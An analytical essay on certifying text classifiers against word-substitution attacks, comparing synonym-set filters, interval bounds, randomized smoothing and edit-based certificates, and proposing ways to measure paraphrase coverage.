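A certificate over a product of substitution sets needs every set to be fixed before any word changes. A filter meets this condition if it accepts or rejects each candidate based only on the original text, the position and the candidate. Dictionary lookups, vector thresholds and base-form checks all qualify, as does sense disambiguation if it is run on the original text.

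Language models, grammar checkers and sentence encoders are suitable for filtering synonym sets only if they check each swap separately, in an otherwise unchanged text. Attacks normally apply them to text that already contains several swaps, so the synonyms allowed for one word depend on which other words have been replaced. The attack BAE compares each text with the version just before the latest swap, so a long series of small changes can pass even if the final text is far from the original.

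| Repair | What it removes | What it costs or misses | Sets independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense disambiguation | synonyms of other senses | wrong guesses; very small sets | yes |
| Higher vector threshold | loosely related words | keeps word forms; leaves more words without substitutes | yes |
| Part-of-speech and base-form checks | most word forms | misses "taxation" for "tax"; drops "merchandise" for "goods" | yes |
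| Language-model probability | unidiomatic words | keeps fluent antonyms | if it scores each swap alone |
| Large language model as judge | potentially every type of bad swap | varies between runs; unknown accuracy | if it judges each swap alone |
| Sentence encoder | few bad swaps | usually keeps antonyms | if it compares each swap alone |
| Grammar checker | about one in five wrong verb forms | misses the rest | if it checks each swap alone |

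Checking swaps one at a time can accept two swaps that are fine separately but clash when they occur together. It can also reject swaps that work only together. For example, in "a nice concept", changing "nice" to "agreeable" requires changing "a" to "an". Each change alone is ungrammatical, so a strict filter would reject both and exclude "an agreeable concept".

A certificate for the full perturbation space also covers the texts that pass a whole-text filter, so using such a filter doesn't invalidate the proof. But the classifier must also be right on the texts the filter rejects, so fewer inputs get certificates. Enumeration can avoid this by skipping the rejected texts, but only when the space is small enough to list. Interval bounds can't skip them, because the bounds aren't computed text by text.

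## Certifying one classifier under different synonym sets

If one filter removes "urge" from the synonyms of "recommend" and another keeps it, the same classifier can be certified under the first filter's list but not the second's. A made-up classifier small enough to check by hand shows why.

### A classifier with five weighted words

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review, subtracts 0.6, and labels the review positive if the result is above 0. "Highly" has a weight of 0.5, "recommend" 1.0, "commend" 0.7, "advocate" 0.3 and "urge" −0.3. All other words have a weight of 0. "I highly recommend it" therefore scores 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.9.

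Suppose only "recommend" has synonyms. The worst rewrite uses the synonym with the lowest weight, so the review gets a certificate if that rewrite scores above 0.

| Substitution set for "recommend" | Worst score | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| the word alone | 0.9 | yes |
| sense-matched: adds "commend" | 0.6 | yes |
| all senses: adds "commend", "advocate" and "urge" | −0.4 | no |

When no word has a synonym, a certificate is easiest to get, but it guarantees only that the classifier labels the original text correctly. Certified accuracy is then the same as ordinary accuracy.

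The choice of synonym list can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Jia and colleagues tested a normally trained network and one trained to be certifiable on film reviews. With an empty list, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so the normal network would rank higher, at 89% compared with 81%. Under their list of neighbours, the normal network's certified accuracy was 0.1% and the other network's was 74.2%.

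### Two views of invalid swaps

One view is that invalid swaps only make a certificate stricter. A certificate still holds when words are deleted from the synonym list, so including invalid swaps can prevent a classifier from getting some certificates but can't weaken the ones it gets.

This is correct for a fixed classifier, but researchers usually train classifiers to get certificates, and the training can change how the classifier scores other texts. Suppose training raises the weight of "urge" from −0.3 to 0.2. The worst score under the all-senses set becomes 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the review now has a certificate. But "urge" now counts as praise, so the score of "I highly urge you to skip it" rises from −0.4 to 0.1, and the classifier labels a warning as positive.

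Training could instead leave "urge" unchanged and raise "highly" to 1.0. This also gives a worst score of 0.1, but "highly overrated" goes from −0.1 to 0.4 because the classifier now relies more on "highly", a word that nobody can swap. Jia and colleagues tried to close a similar loophole by deleting words outside their vocabulary.

The opposing view is that invalid swaps force a classifier to ignore real differences in meaning. This failure, called excessive invariance, occurs when the correct label changes but the classifier's label doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show it in a certified image classifier. In the invented case, both versions of the classifier have the same worst score, 0.6, under the sense-matched set. Only the version that misreads the warning has a certificate under the all-senses set, so ranking the two by certified accuracy under that set would favour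 the worse one.

A certificate forces a mistake only if its perturbation space contains a text whose correct label differs from the original's. Nonsense such as "I highly urge it" may have no clear label, so the damage depends on what else the classifier changes to label it positive. A classifier that uses context could label that text positive and "I highly urge you to skip it" negative. The invented classifier can't do this because it gives each word a single weight.

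Real classifiers lose accuracy when trained for certificates, but it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from invalid swaps. The certifiable network in Jia and colleagues' study reached 86% accuracy on its training reviews, below the normal network's 89% on unseen ones. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the swaps may add a lot of noise, or that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Huang and colleagues found a smaller loss, from 84.8% to 81.7%, using their short PPDB list and allowing at most three swaps.

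A cleaner test would train the same network on three lists: the original, one without the swaps that readers reject, and one with the same number of swaps deleted at random. If accuracy recovered only with the second list, the rejected swaps would be the likely cause. If it recovered equally with the third, the list's size would be a better explanation.

The errors that remain after certifiable training may also help identify bad entries in the synonym set. Jia and colleagues found that the genetic attack either fooled their certifiable network with a couple of word swaps or didn't fool it at all. With so few swaps to check, a person can judge whether each failure comes from the synonym set or the classifier.

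### How one distant synonym widens the bounds

A synonym list can also prevent certification even when the classifier labels every rewrite correctly. With interval bounds, this happens because the box around the synonyms' word vectors contains points that match no word.

Suppose each word's weight in the invented classifier is the sum of two coordinates: "recommend" is (1.0, 0.0), "commend" is (0.6, 0.1) and "advocate" is (−0.2, 0.5). The synonym list now has only these three words, without "urge". The worst real rewrite uses "advocate" and scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the classifier is right on every text the list allows.

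The box takes the lowest value of each coordinate separately, which is −0.2 for the first (from "advocate") and 0.0 for the second (from "recommend"). The proof therefore has to allow for a word at (−0.2, 0.0), which would give a score of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the proof fails. Without "advocate", the bound is 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

Adding each word's coordinates before drawing the box solves the problem here. The three words then have the values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the lowest is the true worst case. Jia and colleagues similarly pass each word vector through a learned layer before computing the box. When they left out the layer, or computed the box before it, they got at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews. With the same synonym list and the layer applied before the box, they got 72.5%.

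Training also uses this layer to bring synonyms closer together. After certifiable training, the layer narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after normal training. Narrower boxes make the proof easier, but training doesn't distinguish good synonyms from bad ones, so the incentive to move "urge" towards "recommend" is the same as the incentive to move "commend" there.

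*Growth bounds* are another way to limit the effect of a swap. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduces growth bound matrices (GBM), which cap how sensitive each output is to each input coordinate. If a swap changes coordinate j by δⱼ and the cap is Mⱼ, then

change in output ≤ M₁|δ₁| + M₂|δ₂| + …

The synonym list affects the bound through δ, so a synonym with a distant vector again loosens the bound the most. In S-GBT, Bouri and colleagues add a term for the network's curvature, and this term quadruples when the distance doubles. With the same caps M, the term can only loosen the bound, because the caps already hold for every input. The new inequality therefore can't certify anything for an already trained network that the old one doesn't. Any improvement has to come from training with the curvature penalty.

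### When smoothing cannot give a certificate

The synonym list affects randomized smoothing through q, the overlap between the smoothing sets of a word and its synonyms. In the method of Ye and colleagues, the winning margin in the vote must exceed 2 × (1 − the product of all the q values) for a certificate. Small changes in q have a large effect when they apply to many words. The table assumes ten words with the same overlap, q = 1 for all other words, and two classes.

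| Overlap q of the ten words | Required margin | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | impossible |

A margin can't exceed 1, so in the last case even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A single synonym can have the same effect if it shares only half of the original word's smoothing set, because then q = 0.5 for that word and the required margin is at least 1, whatever the rest of the text contains.

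These thresholds apply to the exact vote shares, which Ye and colleagues estimate from 5,000 random rewrites. With two classes, their allowance for sampling error adds about 0.05 to the margin required in the sample.

The required margin depends only on the text and the word lists, so a researcher can work out before training how many test texts could get a certificate. If the product of the q values for a text is 0.5 or less, no classifier can reach the required margin, however accurate it is. Ye and colleagues prove that their bounds are the best possible for a method that knows only the vote shares, so certifying such a text would require more information about the classifier.

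A swap budget makes the condition easier to meet, because it counts only as many words as the budget allows, starting with those that have the lowest overlaps. With ten words at q = 0.9, the required margin is 0.20 for one swap, 0.54 for three and 0.94 for six. At seven swaps it exceeds 1. The same synonym list can therefore support a certificate for a few swaps but not for unlimited swaps.

High overlap doesn't mean that the swaps are valid. Suppose the invented classifier has its original weights, and its four verbs are all listed as synonyms of each other and of no other words. The verbs then have the same smoothing set, so q = 1 and any positive margin is enough. The vote on "I highly recommend it" uses each verb a quarter of the time. Three of the four resulting texts score above 0, so the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the review gets a certificate for the all-senses set that the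 original classifier couldn't get.

But the vote on "I highly urge you to skip it" uses the same four verbs with the same weights, so it is also 75% positive, even though the original classifier labelled this warning correctly. Smoothing has produced excessive invariance without changing the classifier's parameters, because the random rewrites hide which of the four verbs the writer used.

### Small and large spaces in published results

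Published results show how much a normally trained network's robustness depends on the perturbation space. Huang and colleagues tested one on single sentences from film reviews, using their PPDB list and allowing up to three swaps. Its ordinary accuracy was 84.8%, and an exhaustive check found that it classified every allowed rewrite correctly for 69.8% of the sentences. The accuracy of the normally trained network that Jia and colleagues tested fell from 89% to 7.9% under attack.

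A loose proof can't explain this difference, because the 69.8% is exact and the 7.9% is an upper bound on the second network's robust accuracy. The number of rewrites is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues allowed at most 5,136 per sentence, while the median for Jia and colleagues' reviews was 10³¹.

As a result, the benefit of certifiable training looks very different in the two studies. In Huang and colleagues' study, it raised the exact figure from 69.8% to 76.5%, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. In Jia and colleagues' study, it raised robust accuracy from at most 7.9% to at least 74.2%, a gain of at least 66 points. Someone who saw only the first result might reasonably decide that the extra training wasn't worth losing three points of ordinary accuracy.

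The second study also used whole reviews and set no limit on the number of swaps, so the lists aren't the only difference. Jia and colleagues also tested their recipe on shorter texts, in a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where only the second sentence could change. A normally trained network that ignores word order scored 40.5% under attack on this task, compared with 9.6% for a similar network on film reviews. The tasks differ too, but the result suggests that text length accounts for a good part of the gap.

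Certified accuracy can also rise while the synonym list stays the same. When Huang and colleagues gave their network counter-fitted vectors as input but kept the PPDB list, interval bounds could verify up to 33.2% more sentences. The exact robust accuracy also rose, so the classifier became more robust as well as easier to verify, but the certificate still covered the same substitutions.

### Why 74.2% became 79.74%

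The method of Jia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB reviews in their own study, but 79.74% as a baseline in the study by Ye and colleagues. Both figures are for a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. The two studies differed in several ways besides their synonym lists, so the gap may not be due to the lists alone.

| | Jia and colleagues | Baseline in Ye and colleagues |
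|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | up to 8 neighbours, with a language-model filter | all words with cosine similarity of at least 0.8, no filter |
| Test reviews | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Training | stopped according to certified accuracy on development reviews | 60 epochs (passes through the training data) |
| Words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary | deleted | not stated |
| Certified accuracy | 74.2% | 79.74% |

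The 5.5-point gap is probably not all due to chance, because two independent random samples of these sizes would normally differ by no more than about 3.5 points. The sample size behind the second figure is slightly uncertain, because 79.74% of 1,250 isn't a whole number of reviews. The percentage may be an average over several runs.

Training could easily account for a gap this large. The certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% when they trained it against the full-sized boxes from the start instead of enlarging them gradually. It rose to 74.5% when they kept another training setting fixed.

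The lists may still have contributed, because the second adjustment that Ye and colleagues make to the vectors tends to make unrelated words less similar. Fewer pairs may then reach the threshold, leaving more words with no synonyms and making certificates easier to get, even though their rule looks more permissive. Comparing the average size of the substitution sets would test this explanation. Measuring the effect of the lists on certified accuracy would require certifying one trained network on the same reviews under both lists.

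The task can affect certified accuracy more than either synonym list does. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, Ye and colleagues use the same recipe for synonyms and report certified accuracies of 14.00% for the same baseline method and 24.92% for their own. Five classes are harder to tell apart than two, and swaps probably meet the label standard less often. For example, changing "good" to "great" leaves a review positive but could turn four stars into five.

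### Which lists the 2025 and 2026 comparisons share

The most recent comparisons put many defences in one table, but the defences may not all have faced the same swaps. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and Bouri and colleagues both state the eight-neighbour recipe but test the defences with PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO, which they describe as drawing swaps from three other sources. Neither study makes clear whether it restricted these attacks to the eight neighbours.

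The IMDB results are odd if each attack used its own synonym source. Each of the four older defences has nearly the same accuracy under all three attacks, varying by at most 3.3 points for any one network. The convolutional network trained with interval bounds, for example, scores 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9%. GBM scores 76.3% and 76.6% under the first two attacks but 84.3% under PSO, and S-GBT goes from 80.3% and 83.0% to 92.3%.

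Bouri and colleagues attribute their result under PSO to controlling curvature, which should help against combinations of swaps. The result could also arise because the older defences were tested against PSO with a different synonym list or settings. The two studies print identical figures for these defences, so the second comparison isn't independent evidence.

The 2025 study claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bounds, but this is also an accuracy under attack. The numbers match the PSO results for a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, where GBM reaches 84.3% and interval bounds reach 67.6%. They can't be compared with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved.

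The 2025 study also reports results on a random sample of the test set, whereas Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the classifier got right beforehand. Multiplying the S-GBT results by the classifier's ordinary accuracy puts them on roughly the same scale as the 2025 study's. The table shows the adjusted result for PSO, the attack on which S-GBT scores highest.

| Dataset and network | GBM | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT as a share of all texts |
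|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, recurrent | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

If the GBM figures include all sampled texts, the apparent improvement is a loss in every row. The same calculation reverses the ranking under the other two attacks.

A comparison of BERT defences in the 2025 study shows how misleading a mismatch between synonym lists can be. It gives the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues an accuracy of 9.5% under TextFooler, although they reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% for BERT on the same dataset. No attack limited to the swaps covered by the certificate could push the same voting classifier's accuracy far below 87.35%, but the 2025 study ran TextFooler with its default settings, which allow many more swaps. The study also doesn't explain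 how it obtained the 9.5%, so the figure may be for a BERT model without the vote that the certificate requires.

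## Measuring which natural paraphrases the set leaves out

An attack that uses words outside the certified list, or a person who phrases the same opinion differently, can fool a classifier without contradicting its certificate. Coverage is the share of natural, meaning-preserving rewrites of a text that lie inside its perturbation space. Reading a synonym list will reveal bad entries, such as "aloud" for "loudly", but not missing ones, so measuring coverage has to start from paraphrases that people write.

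### A procedure

1. Pick sentences from test texts that have certificates.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the synonym list to put each sentence in their own words without changing its meaning.
3. Have other readers compare each rewrite with the original, and discard any that change the meaning.
4. Split the rewrites into words the way the certificate's software does, and align each one with its original.
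5. Count a rewrite as covered if it has the same number of words as the original, every changed word belongs to the substitution set at its position, and the number of changes is within the swap budget.

Coverage is the number of covered rewrites divided by the number left after step 3.

Step 3 is especially important if a language model writes the paraphrases. In the chatbot example from Casadio and colleagues, the model changed the meaning of the question, so counting such a sentence as a gap would be a mistake.

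Coverage depends on the wording of the instructions in step 2. People told to replace some words will mostly produce swaps, so coverage will look high. If they are told to say the same thing in their own words, they will also reorder, shorten and expand the text. The second instruction is closer to how language varies in practice, but either can be reasonable, so a coverage figure should come with the exact instructions used.

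Coverage is more useful when measured on single sentences than on whole reviews, because coverage of whole reviews would be close to zero for good and bad lists alike. Suppose a list covers half of the rewrites of any one sentence, and someone rewrites all ten sentences of a review. If the sentences are independent, the chance that the list covers the whole rewritten review is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

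A few hundred rewrites are enough to roughly estimate a synonym set's coverage. If the set covers none of 300 independent rewrites, its true coverage is probably below 1%.

### Five rewrites of one line

For the earlier invented review line "a nice concept fails loudly", the list has "good" and "pleasant" for "nice", "idea" for "concept" and "aloud" for "loudly". It has no synonyms for "a" or "fails". In this example, the certificate also allows at most one swap.

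| Rewrite | Why the space leaves it out |
|---|---|
| a good idea fails loudly | swap budget exceeded: the list has both swaps, but the budget allows one |
| a nice concept flops loudly | missing synonym: "fails" has no substitutes |
| a nice concept crashes and burns | multiword phrase: three words replace "fails loudly" |
| a nice concept that fails loudly | insertion of "that" |
| a nice concept loudly fails | reordering |

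The set covers none of the five rewrites. Removing the budget raises coverage to 20%, and adding "flops" to the list raises it to 40%. No sensible synonym list can cover the other three rewrites, so a word-for-word certificate could reach at most 40% on this sample. A researcher can calculate this maximum before building any list, by counting the rewrites that differ from their originals only in single words.

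Adding the other paraphrases would also add ungrammatical sentences. To include "a nice concept loudly fails", the list would have to allow "loudly" to replace "fails" and "fails" to replace "loudly". Because the space contains every combination of substitutions, it would also include "a nice concept loudly loudly" and "a nice concept fails fails".

Step 5 needs only a position-by-position comparison, but sorting the failures requires the alignment. Without it, the inserted "that" looks like two wrong swaps and an extra word. Phrases can be even more misleading. "A nice concept falls flat" has five words, like the original, so the set seems to be missing two synonyms, "falls" for "fails" and "flat" for "loudly". Someone who relied on this comparison would add "flat" to the synonyms of "loudly".

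Some rewrites fall outside the set for several reasons at once. "A good idea that flops" makes two listed swaps, uses a synonym the set lacks, inserts a word and drops another. Recording every reason is useful because fixing only one would still leave the rewrite outside the set.

### How 10³¹ texts can miss most paraphrases

A set of rewrites can be very large and still leave out simple paraphrases. The median IMDB review in the study by Jia and colleagues has 10³¹ possible rewrites, but 33 words with eight alternatives each are enough to produce that many, since 9³³ is about 3 × 10³¹. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a study of certificates against small edits, puts the average IMDB review at 231 words. In a review of that length, the other 198 words would be the same, and in the same places, in every rewrite. The set would exclude a version that used "really" once more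 or joined two sentences together.

Most of the 10³¹ texts also look nothing like human rewrites. In this example, only 264 of them differ from the original by a single swap, and a text drawn at random differs in about 29 of the 33 replaceable words.

There are probably far more natural paraphrases than texts that synonym swaps can produce. If a review has ten sentences and people could put each one in 10,000 natural ways, there are 10⁴⁰ paraphrases. A space of 10³¹ texts could contain at most one in a billion of them, even if every swap were valid. It could contain a larger share of the paraphrases people actually write, because people don't choose evenly among all the possibilities and may prefer light rewording. Measuring that share requires a sample of human rewrites.

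Published results for synonym lists are mostly certified accuracies and sizes of spaces, and neither measures coverage. The nearest published measure is the "generalisability" that Casadio and colleagues define for regions in a space of sentence vectors. A region generalises poorly if it contains few or no vectors of real sentences. They test this with sentences altered by a program, so their measure depends on the kinds of alteration the program makes. In 2024 they noted that earlier studies using similar regions had not reported generalisability. Anyone who needs a coverage figure for a particular synonym list will therefore probably have to measure it themselves.

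### What happens just outside the list

Low coverage would matter less if classifiers that are robust inside their certified space were usually robust just outside it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Double Perturbation*, using single sentences from film reviews. They trained three kinds of network with Jia and colleagues' interval-bound method, and a small transformer with a related method that aims for robustness to up to six substitutions. All four models used Jia and colleagues' synonym list.

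They then ran the genetic attack, which uses counter-fitted synonyms, and BAE, which uses words predicted by a language model. The table shows the share of sentences on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | Genetic, normal training | Genetic, certifiable training | BAE, normal training | BAE, certifiable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 57.0% | 28.0% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
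| Convolutional | 62.0% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| Recurrent | 60.0% | 24.0% | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Transformer | 73.0% | 56.0% | 74.3% | 71.6% |

Certifiable training cut the genetic attack's success rate by 17 to 39 percentage points, but BAE's by only 3 to 7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BAE does better on these networks because it may use words outside the counter-fitted list.

That is probably right, but the gap overstates how often the networks fail on real paraphrases. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, BAE turned "a bad high school production" into "a great high school production", and the network correctly changed its prediction to positive. Swaps that change the correct label in this way are probably common, given the low label agreement that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for BAE.

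Some real failures almost certainly remain. BAE fooled the certifiably trained convolutional network on 64.4% of sentences and the genetic attack fooled it on 23.0%, so at least 41% of sentences withstood the genetic attack but not BAE. This estimate is approximate because Zhang and colleagues ran the slow genetic attack on only 100 of the 872 sentences. Even if half of those BAE swaps were invalid, the network would have failed on a valid swap in about a fifth of all sentences. The results don't include how many of those sentences had certificates.

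The main experiment in the study went further. Instead of looking for a swap that breaks the prediction on a test sentence, Zhang and colleagues looked for a nearby sentence on which a listed swap breaks it:

1. Choose a word in the test sentence and one of its listed synonyms, preferring the pair that the classifier treats most differently when it sees each word alone.
2. Change up to six words of the sentence, using a language model to keep it natural. The new sentence need not mean the same as the old one.
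3. Stop when the classifier gives different labels to the new sentence with the original word and with its synonym.

One test sentence compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease", meaning the musical. Once "grease" was replaced with "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy", which the list gives as a synonym, changed the bag-of-words network's prediction from negative to positive.

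This search succeeded for 96.0% of the test sentences on the certifiably trained convolutional network and 96.2% on the transformer, after changing 1.3 words on average. Its lowest success rate was 77.5%, on the recurrent network.

These cases suggest that robustness to listed synonyms is very local. A paraphrase with one unlisted word is a new sentence, and a swap that was harmless in the original may not be harmless there. The cases don't contradict any certificate, because each certificate covers swaps in only one sentence. They may not be failures on paraphrases either, since the nearby sentences may differ in meaning.

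Zhang and colleagues had human annotators check 100 of the successful cases, taking the median of three answers per case. The synonym swap kept the perceived sentiment in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the altered ones. So the classifier's change of label may have been correct in roughly three cases out of ten. Applying the 71% to the convolutional network would reduce its failures from 96% of sentences to about 68%, which is still a lot. The annotators also rated the altered sentences nearly as natural as the originals, at 3.63 compared with 3.87 out of 5.

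The 85% figure is also a little worrying for the synonym list, because it means a listed synonym changed the sentiment in about 15% of ordinary test sentences. Some of that may be noise, since annotators don't always agree with themselves. The search also favours the synonym pairs that a classifier treats most differently.

### Rules and regions instead of lists

One response to low coverage is to define the allowed rewrites in some way other than a list. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that robustness on "the movie was good" extends to "the film was nice" but not to "an enjoyable thriller". They propose *semantic robustness*, which replaces the synonym list with a linguistic rule, meaning a procedure that rewrites a text according to some feature of language. If p is the classifier's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the texts that the rule generates from x, the classifier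 is robust to the rule at x when

average of p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance.

A rule can add, remove or replace words, so it can generate all five types of rewrite in the table. It can also change the label, as in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's example of a negation rule that turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". To pass, the classifier has to change its answer. A synonym certificate can't express this, because its formula requires the original label for every text in the set.

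Semantic robustness is closer to a well-designed test than to a certificate. It is an average over generated texts, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier gets every one right. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, an average of 0.85 is enough to pass. The definition also relies on an "oracle" that solves the task perfectly and rejects irrelevant texts, and in practice people or hand-written templates have to do this job.

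Casadio and colleagues still seek a proof of robustness, but over a region of vector space instead of a set of word substitutions. They turn a sentence and several altered versions of it into vectors, then draw a box around the vectors, rotated to fit them more closely. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label at every point in the box. The altered versions can differ from the original in characters, words or whole phrasings, so the box can contain the vector of a sentence of any length and word order.

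Coverage is also easier to measure for a box, because step 5 needs no alignment. The researcher computes a rewrite's vector and checks whether it lies inside the box. But the step from sentence to vector can't be reversed, so nobody can list the sentences in a box in advance. Researchers have to test sentences to find out which ones it contains, whereas they can read and criticise a synonym list before anyone relies on it.

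Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Casadio and colleagues report that boxes built from altered sentences were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed size around each sentence, partly because of the boxes' size and partly because of their shape.

### Certificates for other operations

*Text-CRS* still works at the word level but adds reordering, insertion and deletion to synonym substitution. Each operation has its own type of random noise and certified radius.

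For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups of λ positions, and the radius is

λ × (vote share of the correct label − vote share of the runner-up)

The distance between two orderings is the total number of places that words move. In "a nice concept loudly fails", two words each move one place, so the distance is 2. With λ = 10 and a margin of 0.7, the radius is 7, so the certificate covers this rewrite.

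It also covers some reorderings that reverse the meaning. Changing "not bad, just good" to "not good, just bad" moves two words by two places each, for a total distance of 4. A smaller radius, such as 2.8 with λ = 4, would admit the earlier change and exclude this one, but only because the words in this one happen to move further.

Inserted words can be anything. The insertion certificate adds noise to the word vectors, and it covers a particular word only if that word's vector is close enough to the one it displaces, which in a short text is padding at the end. It may therefore cover "not", whatever that does to the sentence, and leave out a harmless word whose vector is too distant. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues object that certificates based on vector distance typically can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit.

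### Any few edits, including "not"

AdaptDel (Huang et al., 2025) uses neither the synonym list nor the vectors. It certifies a text against any r edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes one word. The classifier votes on many copies of the text, each with most of its words randomly deleted.

A simplified case with two classes shows why deleting words can protect against other edits. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion, and an attacker has replaced r words. With probability 0.9ʳ, the program deletes all r of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. The vote for the correct label can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ, and the certificate holds if

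(vote share of the correct label) − (1 − 0.9ʳ) > ½

With a vote share of 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.54 for five replaced words and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers five.

AdaptDel refines this by deleting a larger share of longer texts. With a deletion rate of 90% for an IMDB review of average length, the certificates covered 2.86 edits on average, counting misclassified reviews as zero, and ordinary accuracy was 87.99%. Raising the rate to 95% increased the average to 4.26 edits but lowered accuracy to 85.25%.

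The median certified space at the 90% rate held at least 10¹⁴ texts. This is far fewer than the 10³¹ of Jia and colleagues, but the smaller space can include insertions and reorderings that the larger one excludes.

The inequality depends only on how many words change, not on which words they are. "The movie was good" becomes "the film was good" with one substitution and "the movie was not good" with one insertion. A certificate for one edit must guarantee the label "positive" for both. A classifier that labels both sentences correctly therefore can't have such a certificate for "the movie was good", however strong the proof method is. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

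How much this matters depends on the length of the text. One "not" rarely reverses the verdict of a 231-word review, so a certificate could plausibly cover about three arbitrary edits there. In a single sentence, one edit can often change the label.

*CluCERT* reports radii for short texts. Its guarantee covers any replacement of up to d words but no insertions, so "not" can enter a text only by replacing another word, as when "very good" becomes "not good". The average radius was 3.51 words on news items, 1.58 on single sentences from film reviews, and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing one number in such a problem usually changes the answer, so a correct solver should rarely have a radius of one word or more. Either the model's answers often did not depend on the numbers, or the radii are too large.

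The second explanation is plausible, because the bound isn't a strict proof. CluCERT hides some words of the text, fills the gaps with similar words, and requires

(vote share of the correct label) − (vote share of the runner-up) > 2 × γ × Δ

Here Δ is the largest possible chance that at least one changed word stays visible, and γ is the chance that a visible change alters the prediction. The safe value for γ is 1. CluCERT instead uses the vote share of the predicted label, which is justified only if an independence assumption holds. Take a text of 20 words with two left visible and a vote of 80% to 20%, which gives a margin of 0.6. For four changed words, Δ is 0.37. With γ = 1, the required margin is 0.74 and the certificate fails, but with γ = 0.8 the required margin is 0.59 and it holds. Using the vote share for γ therefore raises the certified radius from three words to four.

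Another weak point is how the method fills the gaps. The proof assumes that if every changed word is hidden, the original and the changed text lead to the same random rewrites. That would be true if the method guessed the missing words from the visible ones, but it has to look up the hidden word to find a WordNet synonym, and different words, such as "good" and "bad", have different synonyms.

### Counting what should stay outside

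A space that contained every possible text would have 100% coverage, so ranking certificates by coverage alone would favor the widest one. The researcher therefore needs a second sample, which they can collect by asking people to change each sentence as little as possible to reverse its label. They can then count how many of the edited sentences the space includes.

The invented line shows how the two counts can differ. The last row of the table is a reversal, and the other rows are the five paraphrases from before.

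| Rewrite | In the list's space without a budget | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| a good idea fails loudly | yes | 2 |
| a nice concept flops loudly | no | 1 |
| a nice concept crashes and burns | no | 3 |
| a nice concept that fails loudly | no | 1 |
| a nice concept loudly fails | no | 2 |
| a nice concept never fails | no | 2 |

A certificate for any two edits covers four of the five paraphrases, while the synonym list covers only one. But the two-edit certificate also covers "a nice concept never fails", which reverses the original meaning, and guarantees that the classifier will label it negative. A one-edit certificate excludes that sentence but covers only two of the paraphrases.
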